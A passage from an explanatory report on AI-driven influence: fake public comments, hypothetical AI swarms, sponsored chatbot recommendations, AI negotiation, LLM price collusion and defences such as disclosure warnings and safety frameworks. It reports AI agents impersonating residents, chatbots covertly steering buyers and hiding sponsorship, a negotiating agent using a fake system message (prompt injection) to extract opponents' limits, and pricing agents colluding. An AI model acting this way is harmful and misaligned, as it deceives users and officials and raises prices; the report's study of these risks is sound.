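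A smaller campaign near San Francisco produced more direct complaints of forgery. The region's air district was considering when to enforce a rule that would eventually phase out gas water heaters in 2.8 million homes. *Chevron Gave $150K to Bay Area Group Accused of Using AI* (Green, 2026) reports that at least 85 of the letters asking the district for more economic studies came from a software company that uses AI. It also reports that the Bay Area Council, a business group, had paid the company. *Investigate the AI campaigns flooding public agencies with fake comments* (2026), a Los Angeles Times opinion piece by advocates of the rules, reports that ten residents said they had never sent the emails that carried their names. In spring 2026, the district's staff recommended a one-year delay.

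Chevron, an oil company and member of the Bay Area Council, gave the Council about $150,000 in the second quarter of 2026. This doesn't show that Chevron paid for the letters, because the opinion piece was already discussing them on 1 April, the first day of that quarter, and the Council hasn't said what the money was for.

Eighty-five letters could matter to a local board, which may otherwise hear from almost nobody. A few dozen emails to Councillor Reyes would look more believable than 20,000 and might have the same effect, so an agent working on the parking contract would have no reason to send 20,000.

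### Could AI imitate a whole movement?

A comment campaign usually ends once the board has voted. Schroeder, Cha and colleagues (2025), in *How malicious AI swarms can threaten democracy*, warn of something that could last much longer. Their paper, which *Science* published in 2026, defines a malicious AI swarm as a set of AI agents that:

- keep the same identities and memories over time
- work towards shared goals while varying their tone and content
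- adapt to people's responses as they happen
- need little human supervision
- can operate across several platforms

A swarm of AI agents could join many online communities, learn how their members talk and promote the same view in different words. Schroeder and colleagues call the result synthetic consensus. Like other astroturfing, it relies on people's tendency to conform. It also makes their judgements less independent, as a shared adviser does.

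Older networks of fake accounts were easier to detect because they posted similar messages at similar times. AI agents with their own slang, interests and posting habits would leave fewer such patterns. They could also test many versions of a message and keep the ones that worked.

Much of this is a forecast. In *AI bot swarms threaten to undermine democracy*, an essay on the same paper, Marcus, Schroeder and Kunst write that they "foresee" swarms. Schroeder and colleagues document more limited cases, such as deepfakes in several countries' 2024 elections and a pro-Kremlin website network that seems designed to get its articles into language models' training data. The AI agent that used false identities to press a software maintainer did something similar on a tiny scale, but the maintainer refused.

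Earlier operations are also a reason for caution about AI's likely effect. Russia's Internet Research Agency used fake Twitter accounts during the 2016 US election, but 1% of users saw 70% of its content, and researchers detected no effect on opinions or turnout. Schroeder and colleagues argue that human staff limited how fast such an operation could work and adapt, and that AI removes those limits. But an operation that produces more posts would still need to get people to read them.

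Swarms might have more effect in small communities, where attention is easier to get. If 40 people regularly discuss council business in a town's online group, 20 invented residents would make up a third of the participants. Councillor Reyes might read that group before a vote on parking. But she might also know many of its members, and then 20 strangers with strong views would look odd to her.

### What if AI reads the letters too?

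Officials who receive thousands of comments have good reason to let AI sort them. *AI Push in Rulemaking Adds New Legal Risks for Federal Agencies* (Lee, 2026) reports that the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention uses a generative AI tool to classify each commenter as supporting, opposing or neutral about a proposed rule. The Department of Transportation uses AI agents to categorise comments and detect their sentiment.

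In these uses, AI reports public opinion to officials without recommending a decision, but a small, consistent error could still mislead them. Suppose 10,000 people comment on a rule and split evenly. If a tool mistakes one in ten opposing comments for neutral ones, it reports 5,000 in support, 4,500 against and 500 neutral, so supporters appear to lead by 500.

Human readers also make mistakes, but different readers tend to make different ones, which partly cancel out. If 30 agencies used the same model, they could all be biased in the same direction, and comparing their results would not reveal it. A lobbyist with access to the model could also rewrite a comment until the model's summary featured it prominently.

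There is little evidence on how often AI advice or summaries change officials' decisions. The JANUS tests found that models with a goal tilt their summaries towards it, but the eight-week field experiment found that hidden persuasion by an assistant had very small effects on ordinary users. The effect on officials could be larger, since they read more closely, or smaller, since they have staff who can check the originals.

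US agencies also have a legal reason to check a model's output, because they must be able to give reasons for their rules. Lee quotes a specialist who says it generally isn't possible to understand how current AI systems reach their conclusions. An agency that relied on a model's count of objections might struggle to explain how it had weighed them.

Sorting comments with AI also doesn't show an agency whether the named senders exist or agreed to write. It may make a large number of false comments more effective by reducing them to a simple total.

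### Who benefits when taking part gets cheaper?

The same tools can help people whom officials and campaigns often ignore. Daniels told Jackson and Martin that a two-question poll cost $15,000 in 2023, and that Ashley, the AI caller, cost her much less. It could also ask open-ended questions, so voters could raise subjects a pollster hadn't thought of. Daniels said her platform might have been very different if she'd had such a tool in earlier campaigns.

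AI could also help citizens. A shift worker who can't attend a council meeting, or a resident who isn't confident in English, could use a chatbot to turn a real grievance into a clear letter. Schroeder and colleagues accept that AI could broaden participation this way if people disclose its use and don't impersonate anyone. Schneier on Security's *AI as Sensemaking for Public Comments* suggests that AI could help officials notice unusual perspectives they might otherwise miss among thousands of comments.

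A tool can distort what officials hear even when it only submits objections from real people who have agreed to it. Planning Magazine describes a British service that lets someone register an objection to housing projects and then automatically submits it against every project being considered. Someone who might once have opposed a building on their own street now appears to oppose every project under review. People who would like to live in those buildings may not know about the plans, so they have no reason to write in support.

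An influence campaign also needs more than writing. A resident with a free chatbot can write as fluently as a lobbyist, but can't contact half a million people and find the 20,000 who agree. Chatbots therefore help residents most when officials consider the reasons given in letters. If officials mainly count letters, whoever can pay for a contact list that large has the advantage.

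## How could AI influence move buyers, investors and prices?

In an experiment from early 2026, chatbots got most people to choose a sponsored product, and few noticed. But little was at stake in the choice, and there is less evidence for purchases that matter more. AI sellers can also keep prices high without persuading anyone, by learning not to undercut each other. In the best-known case involving investors, an AI persona endorsed a cryptocurrency shortly before its value soared, though people supplied the money, the token and much of the publicity.

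### Can a chatbot choose what you buy?

In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026) had 2,012 regular eBook readers choose a book to keep from a catalogue of 5,495. Some used a search engine, and others talked to a chatbot running on one of five models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5. The researchers had randomly marked a fifth of the books as sponsored, so someone choosing at random would pick a sponsored book 20% of the time.

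| How the sponsored books were promoted | Chose a sponsored book | Detection score |
|---|---|---|
| Search engine, sponsored books at the top | 22.4% | 2.9% |
| Chatbot, sponsored books first but described neutrally | 26.8% | 3.6% |
| Chatbot told to persuade | 61.2% | 17.9% |
| Chatbot told to persuade, with a warning and "Sponsored" labels | 55.5% | 35.1% |
| Chatbot told to persuade without being noticed | 40.7% | 9.5% |

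The detection score is based on the share of the books each person named as promoted that really were sponsored, averaged across people. Anyone who noticed no bias scored zero. Only 22.3% of people who talked to the openly persuasive but unlabelled chatbot noticed any bias.

Talking to a chatbot made little difference to which books people chose until the researchers told it to persuade. That instruction led about 34 more people in every 100 to choose a sponsored book. The chatbots nearly always praised sponsored books, but their success was more closely correlated with describing the other books flatly or with warnings. This is only a correlation, because the chatbots adapted their tactics to each conversation. Labelling the sponsored books reduced the effect by only 5.7 percentage points, which wasn't statistically significant. This may be partly because a label shows which book someone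 has paid to promote, but not that the warnings about the other books are part of the same sales pitch.

After choosing a book, participants could swap it for $1. The average book in the catalogue cost $7.40, yet between 61% and 70% of each group took the dollar. Persuaded participants kept their books about as often as everyone else, which Salvi and colleagues take as a sign of genuine conviction. It could also mean that few people in any group cared much which book they got, and weak preferences are easy to shift. A council choosing a parking meter supplier has more reason to check what it is told than these participants had.

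An experiment with more money at stake found no such effect. In *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations* (2026), participants entered a lottery for £97 and decided how much of the prize they would give to a malaria charity if they won. Some first discussed the decision with ChatGPT, some with another person and some with nobody. People preferred the AI's advice, but neither kind of advice changed the average donation. Each group had only about 150 people, so the study could have missed a small effect. Advice can also push some people up and others down without changing the average, whereas an AI that is trying to sell something pushes everyone the same way.

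### Who does the assistant work for?

The user of an AI shopping assistant wants the best product, but the company running the assistant can earn more when the user picks one that pays commission. Suppose two similar flights cost $600 and $1,200, and the company earns a 10% commission only on the more expensive one. Each time a traveller follows the assistant's advice to take that flight, the company earns $120 and the traveller spends an extra $600.

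*Ads in AI Chatbots?* (Wu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested 23 models on a choice like this. The standing instructions suggested favouring sponsored airlines but didn't require it, and the sponsored flight cost nearly twice as much as the alternative. Eighteen of the models recommended the sponsored flight more than half the time. Grok 4.1 Fast did so 83% of the time and Claude 4.5 Opus 28%. On average, the models recommended the more expensive flight to 64% of travellers who seemed well off and 49% of those who seemed poor. They rarely lied about the flights, but they often didn't disclose the sponsorship when they brought up a sponsored airline to travellers who had already picked another. In those cases, GPT-5.1 failed to disclose it 89% of the time and Claude 4.5 Opus 98%.

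Travellers can protect themselves fairly easily in this case by first asking for a neutral comparison table. *Just Ask for a Table* (Maier, Sopa and colleagues, 2026) repeated the tests on ten freely downloadable models and two older ones from OpenAI. When the user asked for the table first, sponsored recommendations fell from 46.9% to 1.0% for the downloadable models and from 53% to zero for OpenAI's.

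A table works well when the options differ in something as plain as price and the user thinks to ask for one. It helps less when the user doesn't know the alternatives. In another test, the model had standing instructions to promote payday lenders, which make small, expensive short-term loans, and the user described being in financial trouble. The two OpenAI models mentioned payday lending in all 200 of their replies. Maier and colleagues counted these replies with a keyword search, which would also pick up warnings about payday loans, but a check of a small sample suggested that almost none were warnings.

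OpenAI began testing adverts in ChatGPT in the United States in February 2026, and by August it had launched them in five more countries, including the UK and Japan. It chooses adverts partly by the topic of the conversation and the user's past chats. In *Testing ads in ChatGPT* (2026), OpenAI promises that adverts don't influence ChatGPT's answers and are clearly labelled and kept separate from them. If OpenAI keeps that promise, its adverts should work more like the neutrally described books, which gained little from being first, than like the chatbot that was told to persuade.

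The company also reported in March that the adverts had not affected its measures of consumer trust. That suggests people don't mind the adverts, but it would be weak evidence that an assistant wasn't steering people's choices, because participants in the book experiment rated the chatbots above the search engine even when the chatbots were pushing sponsored books.

An operator could keep every answer honest and still favour a sponsor through the questions its assistant asks. Suppose a sponsored laptop has the longest battery life in the shop but is also the heaviest. The assistant asks how much battery life matters, never asks about weight, and then recommends the laptop that best fits what the buyer has told it. Someone who inspected only the recommendations would find nothing wrong with them. *Selective Elicitation as a Commercial Influence Channel* (2026) tested this with simulated shoppers,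 hiding the sponsorship from the part of the system that made the final recommendation. The test shows how the choice of questions can bias a recommendation, but not how much real buyers would lose.

### Should a negotiating agent be nice?

Buyers could respond by using their own AI agents. Walmart, Maersk and Vodafone already use AI to negotiate with suppliers, according to MIT Sloan's *Even AI won't tolerate a ruthless negotiator* (2026).

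*Advancing AI Negotiations* (Vaccaro, Caoson and colleagues, 2025) describes the largest test of such agents, a competition between AI negotiators. The researchers invited 253 people to write instructions for an agent, then had every agent bargain with every other. In one task, the agents negotiated the price of a chair. The other two, a lease and a job offer, involved several issues, so each side could concede what mattered less to it. The final version of the competition included more than 180,000 negotiations. The researchers had a language model score each set of instructions for warmth (friendliness and empathy) and dominance (assertiveness and a focus on winning).

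Warm agents closed more deals but got slightly worse terms in them, while dominant agents got better terms. In the negotiations over several issues, warm agents gained more from the extra deals than they lost on terms. Suppose, for example, that each deal is worth $100 to the two sides together. A cold agent that keeps $55 per deal but reaches a deal in only 60% of its negotiations earns an average of $33 per negotiation, while a warm agent that keeps $50 and reaches a deal in 80% earns $40.

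One agent, "The Art of the Deal", had instructions to use ruthless tactics and ignore fairness, and its counterparts often walked away. Another, "Therapist 2.0", had instructions to build rapport above all, and then to use what it learned to get as much value as possible. It did well at both building rapport and getting value.

The agent that claimed the most value used prompt injection, a trick that wouldn't work on a person. It sent its opponent a message that looked like a system instruction, asking it to list its offers from first to last and promising that nobody else would see the answer. Many opponents revealed their limits, but they also rated the encounter among the worst in the competition. A council that used an agent to negotiate the price of parking meters could lose far more to prompt injection than it would because its agent lacked charm.

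All the agents ran on GPT-4o-mini, a small and now old model, and newer models may be harder to fool. The warmth results are correlations between the style of the instructions and the outcome, and people who wrote friendly instructions may also have written better ones in other ways.

### When does a cartel hold together?

If sellers all keep their prices high, they don't need to persuade buyers individually. A coalition of sellers that keeps prices high is called a cartel, and it is vulnerable because each member can gain by cheating.

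Suppose n equal firms sell the same product. If they all charge the high price, they make a total profit of Π in each period and share it equally. A firm that charges slightly less takes all the customers and earns almost the whole of Π, but only once, because the others then cut their prices to cost and nobody makes a profit again. The discount factor, δ, is how much a firm values a dollar next period compared with a dollar now. The two choices are worth:

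Staying loyal: Π/n + δΠ/n + δ²Π/n + … = Π ÷ (n(1 − δ))

Cheating: Π

Loyalty is worth at least as much when 1 ÷ (n(1 − δ)) ≥ 1, which rearranges to:

δ ≥ 1 − 1/n

A cartel of two firms can last if each has a discount factor of at least 0.5, while a cartel of five needs at least 0.8. Suppose the total profit is $100,000 a period and each firm's discount factor is 0.7. With two firms, staying in the cartel is worth $50,000 ÷ 0.3, or about $167,000, to each, so neither wants to cheat to take the full $100,000 once. With five firms, each firm's share is $20,000 a period, so staying is worth only about $67,000 and the cartel collapses.

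Software can help a cartel by detecting cheating sooner. If the other firms take k periods to react, the cheating firm keeps the whole market for that long, and the condition for the cartel to last becomes δᵏ ≥ 1 − 1/n. At a discount factor of 0.9, a cartel of two firms can last even if the reaction takes six periods, while a cartel of five can last only if it takes no more than two.

Faster pricing also makes each period shorter. A firm that values a dollar next year at 90 cents values a dollar tomorrow at about 99.97 cents. If prices change daily and everyone reacts the next day, the condition would allow a cartel of more than 3,000 firms. This is not a forecast, because the condition covers only when cheating is unprofitable, not how thousands of firms would settle on the same price or tell a cheat from a rival with lower costs.

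### Do AI sellers keep prices high?

Simple learning programs can come to charge high prices without communicating with each other. Calvano and colleagues showed this in 2020 with Q-learning, a method in which a program tries different actions and learns to favour those that have brought the highest rewards. *Who Leads and Who Collects* (2026) recounts that two such programs competing on price charged more than competitors normally would. When one cut its price, the other punished it and then both returned to the high price, much as in the cartel calculation. This is tacit collusion, in which rivals keep prices high without an explicit agreement.

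*Who Leads and Who Collects* also cites a study of German petrol stations. In local markets with only two stations, margins rose after both had adopted pricing software, but not when only one had. One would expect this if the programs had learned to keep prices high together, since one program can't do that alone. But most of the research concerns markets with two sellers, and both theory and laboratory experiments suggest that collusion gets harder as the number of sellers grows.

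Language models can settle on high prices without thousands of rounds of trial and error. *Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents* (2026) describes a 2024 study in which Fish and colleagues put language models in charge of prices and told them nothing about colluding. The agents settled on high prices, and small changes in the wording of their instructions made a large difference to how high. The researchers also found that inserting worries about a price war into the agents' written reasoning raised prices, while inserting thoughts of undercutting lowered them, so the reasoning seems to have affected the prices.

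*On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* (2026) found that two identical agents kept prices high when both were patient, which fits the condition on the discount factor. Making the agents differ generally weakened this collusion, but a difference in model size could strengthen it, because the larger model set a high price and the smaller one followed.

When the agents were told not to collude, prices fell to between about $1.03 and $1.05. This was close to the cost of supplying one more unit and below the level that ordinary competition would have produced in the simulation. Regulators could require such an instruction, but sellers have little reason to add it themselves because it removes most of their profit. The agents' sensitivity to wording also means that an operator could raise prices with a harmless-looking phrase about avoiding price wars.

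### Why does competition law struggle with this?

Competition law is mostly about agreements. Cleary Gottlieb's *California's Antitrust Law Amendments Kick In, Targeting Algorithmic Pricing* explains that California's Cartwright Act and Section 1 of the federal Sherman Act both prohibit agreements to restrain trade, such as price fixing. Two shopkeepers who watch each other's prices and separately decide not to cut their own haven't made an agreement, although their customers pay just as much as if the two had settled a price over lunch.

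The second kind of behaviour would be hard to ban outright. A shop has to take account of its rivals' prices to compete, and a court that told it to stop would have to decide what it should charge instead. This legal gap matters less when people have to talk to coordinate, because talking leaves witnesses and emails, but AI agents may be able to coordinate without talking. They often leave written reasoning, but a note about avoiding a price war isn't an agreement with a rival.

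AB 325, an amendment to California's Cartwright Act that took effect on 1 January 2026, bars sellers from using a "common pricing algorithm" as part of a conspiracy to restrain trade. Lathrop GPM's *California Amends Cartwright Act to Prohibit Common Pricing Algorithms* defines this as a method that two or more parties use and that draws on competitors' data to influence prices. According to Morgan Lewis' *California's Algorithmic Pricing Antitrust Amendments to the Cartwright Act Take Effect* (2026), the law also creates liability for coercing others into adopting the prices such an algorithm recommends, and makes all conspiracy claims under the Act harder to dismiss early. Other states and cities had mostly looked at software that recommends rents, as Adams James, Ohana and Ziser Smith note in *AB 325 and SB 763*.

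This best fits a shared pricing service, which advises many sellers just as a shared adviser might advise nine councillors. It fits badly when each seller runs its own agent. If those agents all run on the same company's language model, it isn't obvious whether the sellers are sharing a pricing algorithm or just buying the same tool, as they might buy the same spreadsheet. Lawyers at Sheppard Mullin, whose article PYMNTS summarises, point out that even sharing an algorithm is a violation only if there is conspiracy or coercion, so the law may prohibit little that was legal before. The lower bar for bringing a case could matter more, if it lets more plaintiffs reach the stage where they can demand a company's internal records.

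### The chatbot and the $300 million token

Investors are a different sort of target, because they may buy something only in the hope that others will want it later. In 2024, Andy Ayrey, an artist and web designer in New Zealand, released an AI bot called Truth Terminal that posted shock humour and musings on the social network X. The journalist Burt Helm reported in The Information that it had a few dozen followers until the investor Marc Andreessen noticed it and began chatting with it. According to IBM's *AI agents evolve rapidly, challenging human oversight*, Andreessen asked about the bot's goals and financial needs, and after some discussion agreed to a one-time grant of $50,000 in bitcoin.

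The bot also pitched a token of its own, which only people who had interacted with it enough could buy. The Defiant's *Sentient AI Agent Funded by Marc Andreessen Adopts Its Own Memecoin* reports that users promptly began replying to it in order to qualify. That token was only an idea. In October, an anonymous developer launched a different one, called GOAT. It was a memecoin, a cryptocurrency built around a joke, and Truth Terminal endorsed it. Within about a week, GOAT's market value was close to $300 million and the bot's wallet held more than $500,000, according to Blockworks' *An absurdist AI bot sparked a viral memecoin. Welcome to the future?*

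Horowitz and Andreessen's own account (2024), *Truth Terminal*, credits the anonymous developer with creating the coin. Both it and Protos' *Marc Andreessen gave an AI agent $50,000 of bitcoin* correct a popular version of the story, in which the AI created the coin and got rich by promoting it. The AI wrote posts that amused a famous investor, discussed money with him and endorsed the coin. It is uncertain how much of this the AI did on its own, because Ayrey has said that it was only semi-autonomous and often relied on human discretion.

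Andreessen's attention brought the bot an audience, and traders bought the token. Some may have trusted the bot's endorsement, but others probably bought because they expected the story of an AI with a famous backer to attract more buyers. That is a reason to buy whether or not anyone believes the AI. There is no comparable token without the story, so nobody can say how much the endorsement itself added.

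A token's market value is its latest price multiplied by the number of units, so it can far exceed what buyers have spent. If a token has a billion units and the last one sold for 30 cents, its market value is $300 million. Andreessen's $50,000 was a gift, and he had started the conversation himself. It shows that an AI can persuade a rich person to pay for its upkeep, but not that it can convince an investor to expect a return.

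### Do savers follow AI advice?

Many people might ask an AI how to invest their pension. In *Do People Follow AI Advice?*, Choi, Kim and colleagues (2026) asked 400 South Korean employees with workplace pensions to divide a hypothetical balance among eleven products. Each employee then saw either a riskier or a more cautious AI-generated portfolio and could revise their choice. They earned a bonus that depended on how their portfolio performed.

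People's final portfolios reflected about 37% of the difference between the two recommendations. Roughly four in five participants changed their portfolios, and almost all of those moved towards the advice, but only about halfway. Adding a short explanation made no detectable difference. People who saw the riskier portfolio took more risk, but their expected return relative to that risk did not detectably improve.

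The experiment took place in spring 2024, and nobody's actual pension was at stake. People may be more careful with real savings, or never get round to moving them. But even a partial response can move a lot of money when many people ask the same assistant. Suppose a million savers have $50,000 each, and a change to the model makes it recommend putting 10 percentage points more of their savings into a particular fund. If savers make 37% of the recommended shift, each moves $1,850 and the fund receives $1.85 billion. If the fund tracks the world's largest companies, that could have little effect on share prices. The same amount spent on a small company's shares would push up their price, and anyone who bought them before the change would make a large profit.

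### Where does the market protect people?

A company's need for repeat business protects buyers who can find out that they chose badly. A traveller who pays $1,200 and then hears that the person in the next seat paid $600 may never use that assistant again. But a reader steered from one decent novel to another will never know. When Salvi and colleagues told people which books had been sponsored, the share who kept their book fell by about 5 percentage points among those the chatbot had tried to persuade and about 1 point among those who had used the search engine. Some people reacted to learning of the steering, but not many, and they learned of it only because the researchers told them. A company that fears losing customers can also try to stop them leaving instead of serving them better, as companion apps do when users say goodbye.

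Rival assistants also offer some protection. The gap between 28% and 83% in the flight tests means that a traveller could gain a lot by switching, and asking a second assistant takes seconds. This works less well if all the assistants depend on commission or the traveller doesn't know which is better. Even an assistant that acts only in its user's interest may help less than it appears to, because sellers can respond by raising prices. *Artificial Shoppers and Attention Competition* (2026) makes this point with a model in which AI finds the best products for each shopper and firms then adjust their prices. For example, if an assistant finds a product worth $10 more to a buyer and the seller raises its price by $8, the buyer is only $2 better off.

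Outside audits could help buyers judge which assistants to trust, but they are easy to get wrong. When Maier and colleagues first tried to repeat the flight tests from the published description, a technical setting made the models appear to recommend the sponsored flight only 4.7% of the time, while the original results implied about 65%. Another mistake made the models appear almost perfectly open about sponsorship. An auditor who stopped there would have passed bad models. Results also go out of date. GPT-4o recommended the sponsored flight 45% of the time in the repeat, compared with about 71% in the original, probably because OpenAI had updated it in between. And an auditor who can't see an operator's standing instructions has to guess at them, although they can determine whether 27% or 61% of buyers choose a sponsored book.

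None of this helps much against tacit collusion, because switching sellers is pointless when they all charge the same high price. The usual remedy is a newcomer that undercuts them, and each extra firm makes a cartel harder to sustain. But a newcomer that uses the same kind of pricing agent may quickly learn to match the others' prices.

Market discipline is weakest for promoted assets, because someone selling their own tokens needs each buyer only once, whereas a shopping assistant depends on repeat users.

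## Which defences have been shown to work?

The best-tested defence is to warn people that a chatbot might be trying to persuade them. In experiments published in 2026, such warnings cut the chatbot's effect on people's political opinions by roughly half. Safety tests by developers, changes to how institutions make decisions, and laws against manipulation may also help, but the case for them rests more on reasoning than on trials.

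### Showing people the chatbot's instructions

Rauchfleisch and Jungherr (2026), in *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots*, had 1,500 UK adults talk to a chatbot that argued for one of 60 policies. They chose policies on which AI had been unusually persuasive in the 2025 experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues, and reused the best prompt from those experiments, which told the model to argue from facts and hide its goal. The chatbot had the same instructions for everyone, and only the information around the chat window differed.

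| What people saw | Average shift towards the chatbot's position (points out of 100) |
|---|---|
| No disclosure | 12.6 |
| A card and banner saying that the chatbot was an AI | 13.1 |
| The same, plus its aim and its instructions | 6.3 |

People in the last group read which position the chatbot would argue for and how, and that it had been instructed not to reveal its goal. This disclosure had an estimated protective effect on all 60 issues. People who saw it argued back more in their heads and rated the chatbot as more manipulative, but they weren't significantly angrier. They also wrote slightly more messages than people who saw no disclosure, so their resistance wasn't simply a result of leaving early.

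The AI label probably failed because people already knew they were talking to an AI. At least 98% of each group realised this, and 29.5% of those who saw no label falsely remembered seeing one. Earlier research that Rauchfleisch and Jungherr cite found that labelling written messages as AI-generated didn't make them less persuasive either.

Labelling a chatbot as an AI may matter more when people can't otherwise tell. *Persuasion for Social Good* (Shi, 2025) describes a 2020 experiment in which people were more likely to donate to charity when they thought they were talking to a human. Chatbots were much clumsier then, so the result may partly reflect what people expected of them.

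Few campaigns will volunteer their chatbot's aim, because disclosing it makes people judge them more harshly. In the experiment, people who saw the instructions found the campaign's methods less acceptable and supported stronger penalties against it, by about a third of a point on 7-point scales. The experiment also required people to complete at least two rounds of conversation. In ordinary use, many might read the card and close the window, which would protect them completely but also deprive them of any useful information from the chatbot.

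### Does a general warning work too?

A warning would be easier to use if it didn't depend on the operator's cooperation. *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion* (Orchinik and Rand, 2026) tested a short paragraph explaining that language models can sound confident, that someone can prompt them to persuade or manipulate, and that they may present one side of an issue. In two experiments, 3,208 Americans then talked to a model, which argued against most participants' initial views.

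In the first experiment, on housing policy, the warning reduced the shift by 1.8 points. In the second, on 15 political questions, it reduced the shift by 3.2 points, just short of statistical significance. Some people in the second experiment also learned which side the model would take. The combined warning reduced the shift by 3.5 points, not detectably more than the general warning alone.

Combining the experiments, Orchinik and Rand estimate that warnings removed 48% of the change in opinion, with a plausible range of 37% to 60%. Without a warning, opinions moved by about 8.4 points on average, so roughly 4 points would remain. But this estimate is rough. When they averaged the effect in points instead of percentages, warnings removed only about 2 points. The two averages weight topics differently, so one can't simply be divided by the other.

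Warnings don't always work this well. In the book-buying experiment, a warning and "Sponsored" labels made no statistically significant difference. People who would accept a dollar for their book had little reason to scrutinise a recommendation, while a political argument may give them more to dispute.

Both political experiments also showed participants the warning just before a single conversation. Someone who saw the same banner above every chat for a year might stop reading it.

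Teaching people to recognise manipulation in advance might last longer. *From Diagnosis to Inoculation* (2026) proposes applying inoculation theory, which the psychologist William McGuire developed in 1961, to AI. According to the theory, encountering a weak version of a misleading argument helps people resist a stronger one later. A 2010 review of many experiments found that this protection extends to arguments the training didn't cover. In a field experiment on YouTube, about 5.4 million users saw 90-second videos showing weakened examples of techniques such as scapegoating. Neither the review nor the field experiment tested resistance to a chatbot, which can answer each objection as it comes up.

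### Do warnings also weaken good advice?

A warning that made people ignore everything an AI told them would be a poor defence. Orchinik and Rand found no significant fall in people's general trust in AI, but they didn't test whether warnings weaken accurate or beneficial persuasion.

Other experiments have had mixed results. In the UK experiment, the chatbot argued from facts and the disclosure made it less persuasive on every issue, so people may have discounted good arguments along with bad ones. But in *Just the Facts*, people who knew that an AI would try to talk them out of a conspiracy theory changed their minds about as much as people who didn't know. This may be because a case for a policy is less convincing once people know it is one-sided, while a fact that disproves a conspiracy theory is equally good evidence when it comes from a persuader.

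Suppose a warning halves the effect of all advice, good or bad. Councillor Reyes asks an AI about ten decisions, and each answer would move her 10 points without the warning. If seven answers move her towards the better choice and three move her away from it, the warning does harm by cutting her net gain from 40 points to 20. If only three answers are good, the warning cuts her net loss from 40 points to 20. Warnings therefore make more sense on AI systems that represent someone else's interests, such as the meter company's agent, than on every assistant.

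### How do developers test for manipulation?

Developers can test how a model influences people before they release it. Akbulut and colleagues ran experiments for Google DeepMind that show what such a test can look like, with 10,101 people in the UK, the US and India. In one part, people divided an imaginary $1,000 or its local equivalent between a safe fund and a risky one, talked to a model that favoured one of the funds, and could then stake what appeared to be a real bonus on their choice. Other parts covered public policy and invented health supplements.

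A developer can't judge a model safe by testing it in one country, because results from India differed from those in the UK or the US in 22 of 24 comparisons. Counting manipulative tactics in the model's replies, such as guilt trips, isn't enough to judge its safety either, because using more of them didn't reliably change more minds.

Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) sets out what happens when tests find a dangerous ability. To meet its threshold for harmful manipulation, which Google introduced in September 2025, a model must be able to "systematically and substantially change beliefs and behavior" in high-stakes settings, and the result must be additional harm on a severe scale.

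Google also sets alert thresholds, which are meant to flag that a model may reach the main threshold before the next full assessment. When a model reaches an alert threshold, Google examines it more closely and prepares a response plan, which may include more safety training, monitoring or action against users' accounts. If a model reaches the main threshold, Google can release it externally only after an internal body has reviewed a written safety case and accepted the remaining risk.

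Changing minds isn't enough to cross the manipulation threshold, so a model could beat every human debater in text and stay below it. Google calls the threshold "exploratory" in the framework and may change it substantially. Frontier Risk's *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1* criticises the whole framework for relying on the company's own judgement with little outside accountability.

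Google was still using the harmful manipulation category in October 2026. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) has a section on it that covers both the company's own assessment and independent external testing. According to the report's summary, quoted by the blogger thezvi in *Gemini 4 Argon*, Google couldn't rule out that the model was approaching its thresholds for cyberattacks, biological risks and evading human oversight. The summary doesn't list manipulation among these, which suggests that Google judged the model to be further from that threshold.

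### Why did OpenAI stop tracking persuasion?

In April 2025, by contrast, OpenAI dropped persuasion from the risks it tracks. Persuasion had been one of four main risks, alongside cybersecurity, weapons of mass destruction and model autonomy, until OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) replaced them with three tracked categories.

OpenAI said it would instead handle persuasion by relying on its Model Spec (a public description of how its models should behave), restricting the use of its products for political campaigning and lobbying, and investigating misuse. Shyam Krishna of the research organisation RAND Europe told Fortune (2025) that OpenAI might now be treating persuasion as a broader matter for society and regulators.

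When OpenAI stopped tracking persuasion as a risk category, it removed a possible brake on development. According to *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), if a model reaches the "Critical" level in a tracked category, OpenAI must halt further development until it has specified adequate safeguards. The rule covers only tracked categories, so persuasive ability no longer triggers it. iTnews' *Google's revised AI safety framework adds manipulation protection* reports that OpenAI also stopped checking models for this risk before release, though it planned to monitor for manipulation afterwards.

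The 2025 decision may not be final. In August 2026, OpenAI said it was rewriting the framework, but the reasons it gave concerned hacking and models escaping their test environments (Free Press Journal, *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training*). In October, it reorganised the Model Spec around five values, including honesty and human agency. Under the new version, models should help people make their own decisions (CNA, *OpenAI says human intent at center of updated AI model guidelines*), but OpenAI admits its current models don't yet fully follow it.

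Whether a company has a threshold for manipulative ability is a poor guide to what its models will agree to do. *Revisiting Frontier LLMs' Attempts to Persuade on Extreme Topics* (Kowal, Timm and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models would argue for extreme positions on subjects such as radicalisation. OpenAI's GPT and Anthropic's Claude models almost never complied. Google's Gemini 3 Pro complied with nearly every request, with no need to trick its safeguards, even though Google had a manipulation threshold and OpenAI no longer did.

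Models' refusal to promote terrorism also gives little protection in ordinary politics. In August 2025, Kowal and colleagues found that leading models from all three companies almost always attempted persuasion on controversial topics and conspiracy theories. An operator can also download a free model, which no company can monitor after release. Limiting the length and speed of an AI's messages removed its advantage over coached debaters, but an operator who wants to win has no reason to accept that limit.

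### Can institutions make themselves harder to sway?

Google's framework gives "the viability of social defenses" as one reason not to require costlier security for highly manipulative models, but people outside Google have to build those defences. The case for the main defences is based on how persuasion and voting work, so the calculations below are illustrations, not measured effects.

**Verified identity** makes it harder to invent supporters. In the earlier example, fake letters cut the chance that 50 letters reflected strong opposition from 82% to 27%. If identity checks reduced the chance of receiving 50 letters without strong opposition from 60% to 10%, and real opponents kept writing as before, the chance that 50 letters reflected strong opposition would rise back to 69%.

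But checks would also put off some real residents, such as people who fear their landlord or employer. If checks meant that a town strongly opposed to a plan had a 60% chance of sending 50 letters, down from 90%, officials would miss strong opposition 40% of the time instead of 10%. Checks also wouldn't stop a campaign from finding real people who already agree with it, as CiviClick says it did over gas heaters.

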